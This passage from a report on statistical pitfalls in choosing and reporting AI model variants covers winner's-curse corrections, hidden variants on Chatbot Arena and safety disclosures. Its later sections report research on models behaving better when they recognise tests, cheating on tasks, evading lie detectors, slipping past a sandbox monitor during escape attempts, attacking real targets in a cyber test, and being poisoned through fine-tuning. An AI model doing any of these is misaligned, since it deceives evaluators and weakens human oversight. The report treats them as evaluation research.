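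3. Give each prompt a weight that rises with its score on the scoring part, and take the weighted average of the held-out scores.
4. Repeat over many splits and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the test items, which avoids rerunning the search.

The last step produces confidence intervals that hold for several search budgets at once. The proof treats the shortlist as fixed, so the intervals do not account for variation from a new search.

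Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried SIREN on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, with eleven open-weight models and two ways of searching for prompts. Scoring the winning prompt on the search data could overstate its performance and change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default. A developer relying on that score could therefore have adopted a tuned prompt that brought no improvement.

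But part of the difference may come from SIREN's weights. In the main experiments, each prompt's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, which is between 0 and 1. If one prompt scores 0.80 and four others score 0.70, the best one gets only about 22% of the weight, barely more than the 20% it would get if all five were weighted equally. Always using the top prompt is a different rule, which the method's proof does not cover because the proof requires weights that change smoothly with the scores.

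SIREN suits teams comparing search methods or deciding how much to spend on tuning. It is less suited to a release decision, which concerns a single variant, because a search procedure that works well on average can still select a bad one.

### Conditioning on having won

Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey took another approach in *Inference on winners* (2024). According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), they calculate how the winner's score would be distributed given that this particular candidate won. The developer keeps the original data but compares the score with this distribution instead of the usual one.

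For independent normal scores, the winner's measured rate y has to be below the runner-up's rate r, or it would not have won. If the winner's true rate were θ, the chance of a score of y or lower, given that it won against these rivals, would be

Φ((y − θ)/s) / Φ((r − θ)/s)

where s is the standard error. The corrected estimate is the θ that makes this 50%, and the upper 95% limit is the θ that makes it 5%. Suppose the winner measured 3.2% with a standard error of 0.975 points. Without any correction, its upper limit is 4.8%.

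| Runner-up's measured rate | Corrected estimate for the winner | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 4.2% | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| 3.7% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| 3.3% | 9.7% | 32% |

When the winner is two points ahead, the win is unlikely to be luck, and the method barely changes the score. When the lead is a tenth of a point, the method gives absurd results. After conditioning on such a narrow win, it has so little information left that it cannot rule out a harm rate of 32%, even though nothing in the data suggests one. *Valuing Winners* notes that the intervals can be infinitely long.

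Checkpoints from a single run often have close scores, so this problem will arise regularly. Bonferroni limits for all 20 variants together would put the winner's upper limit at about 5.9% whatever the runner-up scored. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore offer a hybrid. It first calculates a very cautious set of limits that cover every variant at once, then conditions on the winner's true rate being within the limit from that set. If the developer allocates 0.5 of its 5 percentage points of permitted error to the first step, the winner's final upper limit in this example cannot exceed about 6.6%.

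*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) reduces the conditional test to accepting the winner if its p-value is below the significance level times the second-smallest p-value. Of the ten fine-tunes in the familywise example, A and B had the smallest p-values, 0.001 and 0.004. A's p-value would need to be below 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.0002, so A fails, although it passes Bonferroni easily. The evidence that B is safe counts against A, which is a strange property for a safety test. The conditional test can beat Bonferroni only if some variants are clearly above the limit. If B's p-value had been 0.20 and the others higher still, A's would have needed only to be below 0.01.

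Newer methods try to avoid the extremes. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes simultaneous intervals that concentrate their precision on the winner. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, make the selection partly random. If the developer adds noise to the scores before picking, a narrow win uses up less of the information in the data, but the developer will sometimes pick a slightly worse variant.

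### Shrinking scores towards the average

Picking the lowest score still helps when the variants' true rates differ. Suppose the true rates of the 20 variants vary around 5% with a standard deviation of one point, and their errors are independent. On average, the selected variant will have a measured rate of about 2.4% and a true rate of about 3.7%, compared with 5% for a variant picked at random.

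Shrinkage estimates the true rate from how much the variants differ. The measured rates will have a variance of about 1.95 (in squared percentage points), of which sampling noise accounts for 0.95 and real differences for 1. Real differences therefore make up about 51% of the variance, and the developer keeps 51% of each variant's distance from the average. A measured 2.4% becomes

5 − 0.51 × (5 − 2.4) = 3.7%

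If the measured differences between variants are no larger than noise would produce, the developer estimates 5% for every variant. When the variants answer the same prompts, the developer should count only the noise that differs between them, because noise they share does not widen the gaps between their scores.

The method assumes that the variants come from one population with a reasonably regular shape, so it suits 20 checkpoints from one run better than 19 checkpoints and one fine-tune with unusual training data. It can also hide a dangerous variant. A measured score of 12% would shrink to 8.6%, even though the most likely explanation for the score might be that something went wrong in that variant's training. Developers should look at unshrunk scores when searching for problems.

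### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct the leading scores on public rankings by simulating the contest many times. For N tasks, the procedure is:

1. Draw m tasks at random, where m is smaller than N, allowing repeats and keeping all the models' results on each task together.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks, and record how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on all N tasks.
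3. Repeat several thousand times and average the excess.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), and subtract the result from the leader's real score.

Drawing fewer tasks than the original test contains is the important step. Suppose several models are equally good but one leads by a point through luck. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws all N tasks each time, builds that lead into every simulation, so the leader wins more often than it would if the real test were repeated. Drawing only m tasks adds noise, which makes the one-point lead matter less, and luck again decides most of the simulated comparisons. Multiplying by √(m/N) then scales the excess back to the noise level of the full test. Keeping all the models' results on each task together preserves any correlation between the models.

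On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to each score and adjusted both to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the leading score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

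The method was tested by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. The leader's average error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. Full benchmarks have less noise than half-sized ones, so their leaders' scores should be inflated by less than 2.38 points.

The correction gave similar results in a simulation where the true scores were known. It removed most of the bias, cutting the leader's average error from 1.41 to 0.21 points. But the typical error in a single contest (root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, so any one corrected score is still not very precise.

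The proof assumes groups of exactly equal models separated by clear gaps. Xu and colleagues describe this as an idealisation and warn that the method may overcorrect when real differences are about as large as the noise. The method also accounts only for chance in which tasks were chosen for the test, and not for variation in a model's answers between runs or for any versions that developers tested but did not publish.

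The same procedure works for harm rates, with the variant that has the lowest rate as the winner. It is a poor choice when harmful responses are very rare, as is the Romano-Wolf method, which also resamples the data.

### Blind spots that fresh prompts share

All these methods estimate the score a variant would get on an unlimited supply of prompts like those in the test. A variant can do well on such prompts but badly on other kinds of prompts.

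Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced variants of this kind in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. None of the model's answers were misaligned when they told it that they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip".

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with examples of insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as code. Further training does not reliably solve the problem. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour could pass the standard tests and still misbehave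 when a prompt contained cues related to code.

To reach the right conclusion, a developer would have had to test these variants on a different kind of question. Testing them on 10,000 new standard questions would only have made the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Retraining until a variant passes

Suppose a developer has a test that catches 90% of bad variants and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. It trains a variant, tests it, discards it if it fails, and trains another until one passes. If b is the share of all variants that are bad, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the one that passes is bad:

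P(bad | passes) = 0.10b / [0.10b + 0.95(1 − b)]

If half of all variants are bad, a passing variant's chance of being bad is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or 9.5%. If 95% are bad, it is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.0475), or 67%. So whether a passing variant is probably good or probably bad depends on how often the developer's training produces bad variants.

If the variants are independent draws and the developer knows b, the number of discards makes no difference. The first variant to pass after nine failures has the same chance of being bad as one that passes at once. But developers rarely know b, and a run of failures is evidence about it. A variant fails 47.5% of the time if half are bad and 85.75% of the time if 95% are bad, so each failure multiplies the odds of the worse case by 1.8. For a developer that initially considers the two cases equally likely:

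| Discards before the first pass | Chance that 95% of variants are bad | Chance that the passing variant is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 22% |
| 3 | 61% | 45% |
| 5 | 84% | 57% |
| 10 | 99% | 66% |

A developer should record how many variants it discarded. If one variant passes after ten others have failed, the developer should treat that as a reason to change its training method.

This kind of retraining is still much better than training on the test directly. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares the two in an example where 90% of models are misaligned and the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Discarding models until one passes gives a 50% chance of an aligned model. If the developer instead trains with a penalty for failing the test, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned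 model pass, the chance probably stays at 10%, because training would teach misaligned models to pass without making them aligned.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on a test is not always the worse option. It weakens the test, but it may also produce fewer bad models. Suppose 95% of variants are bad, and training on the test reduces that to 30% while the test's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%. A variant that passes then has an 18% chance of being bad, compared with 67% without the training. If training only weakens the test and leaves the share of bad variants at 95%, the developer is worse off. The reply also argues that each discarded model should lower the developer's opinion of its methods, because all the models came from the same people and ideas.

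Real development falls between the two, because developers read the failures and adjust the next variant. The more closely they respond to individual failures, the less the independent-draws calculation applies.

### Experiments on training and selecting against a test

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) examined what happens when a test influences training. They built a dataset of about 65,000 situations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply, and trained a lie detector on a language model's internal activity. Simulated reviewers then chose between the replies, preferring the lie about 73% of the time if the detector missed it and about 5% if the detector caught it. A model trained on these choices would therefore do best by lying undetected.

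The result depended on the training method. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out its own replies, some models evaded the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of replies, models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. This fits the idea that a wider search is more likely to find a test's gaps. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

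Selection can also change behaviour that the selector does not measure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained deliberately flawed models on their own best responses, as picked by a separate reward model. This systematically increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored fell in 13 of 20 runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). A developer that tested only for the second behaviour might have thought its models were improving.

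These experiments concern training and the selection of responses, so they are weaker evidence about discarding whole models. When developers discard whole models, each new variant gets no feedback from the test unless the developer supplies it.

### Models that recognise tests

The most troublesome problem that testing can miss is a model behaving better when it recognises a test. The developer would then be measuring behaviour that won't continue after release, and selection would favour the variants whose behaviour differs most between testing and release.

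Suppose 19 of 20 variants have a harm rate of 5% both in tests and in ordinary use, while the other has a rate of 2% in tests and 15% in ordinary use. If each is tested on 500 prompts, with independent results, that variant will have the lowest measured rate more than nine times in ten. Retesting it on fresh test prompts will still give a rate of about 2%. Testing more variants makes it more likely that at least one is less harmful in tests than in ordinary use.

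In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that such problems are growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from AISI's tests of unreleased models that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

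凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. It also describes a test in which AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI ran this test with the model's safeguards turned off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. A monitor's catch rate measured on last year's models may therefore overstate how often it would catch this year's.

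A model can think about a test without changing what it does. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains of finding little or no estimate in the model's system card of whether this made its behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

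A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that they could complete by cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The figures for Fable 5.1 were 57% and 53%. A developer with a 10% limit on cheating could have passed or failed Fable 5.2 depending on that line. The experiment took only a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

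Older evidence points in the same direction. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research found that removing a model's awareness of a test reliably increased its misbehaviour. But *Propensities Please* (2026) tested 13 open-weight reasoning models and found none that reliably behaved well only because it suspected a test. Some declined the bad action out of honesty, and others took it while acknowledging that they were being evaluated. The problem varies between models, so a developer has to check its own variants.

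Bad behaviour in a test is still good evidence even if the model wrote that the situation was not real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test, so developers should then doubt a good result more than a bad one.

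### Adding a test of a different kind

A second test adds more when it catches more of the bad variants that passed the first. In the table, we assume that the second test also fails 5% of good variants, independently of the first.

| Second test | Chance that a variant passing both is bad, if half of all variants are bad | If 95% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Has exactly the same blind spots | 10% | 68% |
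| Catches half of the bad variants that the first missed | 5% | 51% |
| Catches 90% of them | 1.1% | 17% |

A second test with the same blind spots as the first is useless here, even if all its prompts are new. The chances in the first row are slightly higher than after one test because the second test removes a few good variants and no bad ones.

A developer therefore needs to know a test's sensitivity (how often it catches bad variants), which a pass rate does not show. *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different for a test with 60% sensitivity than for one with 99%. If half of all variants are bad and the test fails 5% of good ones, a variant that passes has a 30% chance of being bad at 60% sensitivity and a 1% chance at 99%.

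To measure a test's catch rate, the developer needs positive controls, which here are variants trained to have known faults. Showing with 95% confidence that the test catches at least 90% of such variants takes 29 controls if it catches them all, and more if it misses any. The controls for the second test should be variants that have already passed the first. If both tests find the same obvious faults, the second may catch 90% of all bad variants and still miss most of those that pass the first.

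The second test should differ from the first in how it could fail. If the first uses standard questions, the second can use prompts that resemble parts of the training data, as Dubiński and colleagues did. If the model might recognise artificial tasks, the developer can use situations from real use, or look for signs of test recognition in the model's internal activity. The developer can also easily run the same task with and without a line announcing a test, though a model that recognises the test anyway may behave well in both versions.

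The developer should keep the second test, like the release set, out of the search. If a variant fails the second test and the developer trains a replacement, the calculation in the table still holds as long as the new variants are independent draws. But if the developer used the failure to decide what to change, the replacement needs a third test.

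## Selective reporting and hidden variants

A developer that tests 27 variants and releases the best one may be doing good engineering, but publishing the winning score without mentioning the other 26 is an error. Readers can't correct for these hidden variants if they don't know how many there were.

Choosing a model and choosing what to report are separate decisions. The winning score from a search tends to be too high because the developer selected the model for that score, a bias known as the winner's curse. If the developer instead publishes the model's score on data not used in the search, readers lose little by not seeing the other variants.

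### What a developer can leave out

| Left out | What readers may then miss |
|---|---|
| Variants | The published harm rate was the lowest of 20 |
| Prompts | The developer removed faulty prompts only where the score was bad |
| Benchmarks | Harmful responses rose on another test |
| Runs | The variant failed twice before it passed |
| Graders | A stricter grader found more harmful responses |
| Comparisons | An older or rival model did better |

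These choices multiply, so a developer with five variants, three benchmarks and two graders has 30 results to pick from. If it discloses only the five variants, a reader who corrects for five tests will correct for far too few.

Leaving something out of a report is harmless if the results played no part in the decision, as when a developer drops a benchmark before running it. Dropping the benchmark after a bad score changes what the remaining scores mean, even if the developer also had a good technical reason.

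### The Chatbot Arena case

The best-measured case of hidden variants comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks AI models by user preference, not safety. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

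*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The team also collected about 5,800 contests directly from the site in early 2025, which revealed unreleased models competing under aliases. Meta had 27 such variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 launch, and Google had ten. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for image tasks. Academic laboratories had none. According to the abstract of the paper's NeurIPS version, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

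To estimate how much a provider could gain this way, Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score. They report a gain of about 100 points with ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points with 20 variants in the main text. These figures are hard to reconcile because, if the scores are normally distributed and independent, the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of either gain would be real.

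The researchers then submitted their own models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. If the margins are 95% intervals, the gap between the identical copies is only 1.1 times its standard error, which is consistent with chance. The gap between the different versions is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

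Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose that their experience submitting models there led to the study.

### How far the operators' reply holds

LMArena, which runs the site, makes some good points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The simulated gain depends mostly on how different the researchers chose to make the variants. The margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. Any provider could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and the rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* already limited the ranking to publicly available models.

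The overlapping margins don't resolve the objection about selection, though, because a provider with many variants can exploit luck. The small Aya models' scores had standard errors of about 11 points. With errors that large, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena estimates that the best of 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes each, which implies about 10 points for 27 variants. Either way, the gain from luck is far below 100 points, but it could still move a model up several places.

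LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as users cast fresh votes. This is right if the site bases the score on fresh votes alone, but if it pools old and new votes, the bias only shrinks. With pooling, a score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 6.6 points too high after another 2,000.

Fresh votes don't undo what a provider learns from private testing. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

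Arena's operators call it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, according to a statement quoted by The Decoder. A variant chosen this way may well please Arena's users more, but its rank is weaker evidence that the variant is better at anything else.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) complained that the Arena's operators, in their first replies, did not address the point about choosing the best score. He wanted a footnote for each top model giving the number of variants tested and the scores of those not released. He also noted that the Llama 4 model that ranked highly was not the one Meta released.

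The site has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The policy Arena updated in April 2026 has no such threshold. Under it, Arena marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until there are enough fresh votes. A provider that offers a model on Arena shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one on Arena. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had disappeared without notice.

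But providers can still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any they like. The policy does not require anyone to publish how many variants were tested. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on retracting scores and a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

### Reasoning without the count

Scientists have a similar problem, known as the file-drawer problem. Studies that find no effect tend to go unpublished, so the published ones give too favourable a picture. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested calculating how many unseen null results it would take to overturn a published finding. Yang and Chen adapt this idea to rankings by asking how many variants a provider could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing.

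Readers can roughly estimate how many variants a developer could have tested before a published lead is no longer significant under a Bonferroni correction. Dividing the lead by its standard error gives z, and dividing 0.05 by the one-sided p-value for that z gives the maximum number of variants, including the published one. A z of 2.61 has a p-value of 0.0045, so the lead remains significant with up to 11 variants. A z of 3.01 has a p-value of 0.0013, which allows up to 38.

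These counts are cautious when the variants are closely related. Yang and Chen therefore model a set of sibling variants and one rival from another provider. Let w be the correlation between the scores of two siblings and b the correlation between a sibling and the rival. In units of one standard error, and leaving out true quality, the scores are

sibling i: √b × Z + √(w − b) × F + √(1 − w) × Eᵢ

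rival: √b × Z + √(1 − b) × Q

where Z, F, Q and the Eᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Z is luck that affects every model, so it cancels out of any lead. F is luck that only the siblings share, Q is the rival's own luck, and Eᵢ is the luck of one sibling. Only the Eᵢ give the provider anything to select.

The null hypothesis is that none of the siblings is truly better than the rival. The case most likely to produce a false lead is the one in which all of them are exactly as good as the rival. Each sibling's lead is then pure luck, and any two leads have the correlation

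r = (1 + w − 2b) / (2 − 2b)

As in Dunnett's test, the leads are correlated even if all the scores are independent. The chance that the best of k siblings leads by more than z standard errors is

P = average over H of [1 − Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))^k]

where H is a standard normal variable for the luck that the leads share. Once H is fixed, the leads are independent, so the k-th power is the chance that all of them stay at or below z. If r is 1, extra variants make no difference. If r is 0, the formula reduces to the one for independent tests.

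For a published z, the reader can find the largest number of variants, k, that keeps P at or below 5%. Repeating this for different values of w gives a sensitivity curve, which shows how many variants the provider could have tried under each assumption without undermining the claim. The curve doesn't estimate how many the provider actually tried.

The next table shows what 27 variants would require if b is 0.5, followed by part of the curve for one real claim. That claim is the top model's lead on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The lead has a z of 2.61 and a measured b of 0.57.

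| Lowest correlation between siblings | z needed with 27 variants | Independent variants that 27 act like | Variants the top claim survives | The same, allowing for errors in the estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 | 165 | 30 |

Without hidden variants, a z of 1.64 would be enough, while a Bonferroni correction for 27 tests requires 2.90. The last column is lower because readers have to estimate b and the standard error from the winner's published data, which the selection may also have distorted.

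With those errors taken into account, the top claim would hold with 27 variants only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.85. In each of 12 families of related public models, the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.79 or lower. Variants in a private family could be more alike, but readers cannot check. The curve uses each family's lowest correlation because a family with a high average can still include one unusual variant, which gives the provider an extra chance of a lucky score.

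Hidden variants make no difference to most claims in the ranking because the leads are already too small to be statistically significant. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases in which a model led the next one in the ranking and the two came from different providers. The typical z was 0.17, and 391 of the leads were not significant on an ordinary test, even without correction. On a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead with a z of 3.01 remained significant under every adjustment they made for 27 variants at a correlation of 0.56.

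Neither ranking has a documented count of private variants. The number 27 comes from Arena, where Yang and Chen found almost no correlation between the scores of models from the same provider. Arena's models face different prompts and voters, so their scores share little random error, whereas models from the same provider that answer one fixed set of questions share a good deal. The 27 variants on Arena therefore need a larger correction than 27 similar models on an ordinary benchmark would.

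The method assumes that the provider fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores. If the provider used the scores to build better variants, the guarantee no longer applies. A claim that fails the test may still be true, and the failure is not evidence that the provider hid anything. Trying many variants is normal. Organisations submitted an average of six models each to the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 3.2% submitted at least 27.

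### A published fall in harmful responses

The same reasoning works for safety claims. Suppose a developer reports that harmful responses fell from 10% with its old model to 5.6% with the new one, on 500 requests each. If the two sets of requests were separate, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90/500 + 0.056 × 0.944/500) = 1.69 percentage points

The fall is 2.6 times its standard error, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.0047. With a Bonferroni correction, the fall remains significant if up to ten variants were tested. If each variant was also tested on its own set of requests, Yang and Chen's formula raises that limit to about 17, because all the variants are compared with a single old score. If the models answered the same requests, z would probably be higher, but a reader would need the results for individual requests to calculate it.

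The limit of ten covers all the results the developer could have chosen to publish. With two variants and seven categories of harm, the developer would have had 14 falls to choose from, and a claim based on the largest one would no longer be convincing. Even if a fall remains statistically significant after the correction, its true size may be smaller than the published figure.

A clearance can withstand far more hidden variants if the test is large. For a 1% limit and n independent prompts with no harmful responses, dividing 0.05 by 0.99^n gives the number of variants the result survives:

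| Prompts with no harmful responses | Variants the clearance survives |
|---|---|
| 299 | 1 |
| 520 | 9 |
| 597 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,158 |

A developer that can't convince readers of how many variants it tested could publish a test of 1,000 prompts with no harmful responses. This guards only against the chance that the chosen variant passed by luck. It doesn't help if the developer removed the prompts that produced harmful responses or used the test results to build the variant.

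A calculation of this kind cannot support a claim that every elicitation attempt failed, because one hidden success would make the claim false. Readers have to rely on the developer's records or on someone who has inspected them.

### What the evidence on safety results shows

There is much less evidence about selective reporting of safety results. The documented cases involve missing, late, miscounted or redacted information. None shows a developer testing many variants for safety and publishing only the best score.

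The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813, though the companies may have tested them privately.

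When so few models have published results, a missing result reveals little about any one model. Suppose half of the 857 models would have scored well and all 31 published results came from that half. About 93% of the good models would then have no published result, compared with all of the bad ones, so a missing result would multiply the odds that a model is bad by only 1.08. If a company instead published results for 95% of its good models and 20% of its bad ones, a missing result would multiply those odds by 16. A missing result is therefore more informative when the company usually publishes them, though there can still be innocent reasons for it.

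Google broke earlier promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model and its tests. According to Fortune (2025), Google said on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". A week later, it had still not published a model card. The delay does not show that the test results were bad.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer, and that the survey was too small and poorly framed to provide much evidence about the risk. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed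 based on the report alone. Such a miscount can be an honest mistake, but readers cannot detect it from the summary alone.

Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Unlike with hidden variants, readers know that evidence is missing, and METR was free to say whether its findings depended on that evidence.

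Private data can also change an outsider's view of a published conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outside reviews can also be published selectively. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, when a developer has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed and can't tell from them whether it blocked others. The veto itself is not evidence that it did. METR expected different terms for future reviews.

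Some evidence suggests that developers report unfavourable results fairly. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report, and METR found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents in September 2026 (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Such disclosures show that these companies publish some bad news, but not how much they leave out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the August 2026 report moderately reassuring, on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

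Governments also leave results unpublished. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completed a study of attacks on AI systems but never released it. Sources told WIRED that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder. NIST declined to comment.

Developers sometimes disclose that they have changed a test, as Anthropic did with its test of resistance to attack. Readers then know not to compare the new scores with the old ones, but they can't tell whether the new model would have done worse on the old test. A developer can show this by running both versions of the test on the same model and publishing both scores.

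## What developers disclose and what the rules require

Leading developers publish long system cards about their tests, but readers can seldom tell from them how many variants the developer tested, how many attempts it made with each, or what it left out. The main laws on advanced AI don't require developers to publish these numbers, although the EU's Code of Practice comes close to requiring developers to report them to regulators.

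### What system cards reveal

In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes testing several snapshots with full safety training, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. Its capability assessment took into account every snapshot's scores, and many of the dangerous-capability results in the card come from whichever snapshot scored highest. This approach is cautious because some snapshots did better on biology and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work, so combining their scores can make the model look more dangerous than any single snapshot is.

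Readers still can't tell how much luck raised the highest scores, because Anthropic writes only that it tested "multiple" snapshots.

Anthropic also disclosed some results that beat its headline figures. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but 81.4% with a changed prompt. On MCP-Atlas, a test of how well models use software tools, it scored 59.5%, but 62.7% at a lower effort setting. On one test of AI research skills, an experimental setup more than doubled the standard setup's result. A developer trying to look good would have made the higher scores its headlines, but for a full picture readers would also need to know how many other prompts and settings Anthropic tried.

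Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 follows a simpler rule, reporting results from the final snapshot unless it states otherwise. Some biology scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, but the rule makes it clearer which model each score describes. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also notes that Anthropic ran its last rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. But reporting only the final snapshot can hide a warning sign, such as a harmful tendency that appeared midway through training and then vanished from the test results.

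OpenAI tests safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and capability at the highest, according to *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for an August update to ChatGPT. Paying users can raise the reasoning effort with a slider, so the safety scores don't cover every setting available to them. To claim that the model is safe at every setting, OpenAI would have to test each one, though it wouldn't need to correct for the number of settings.

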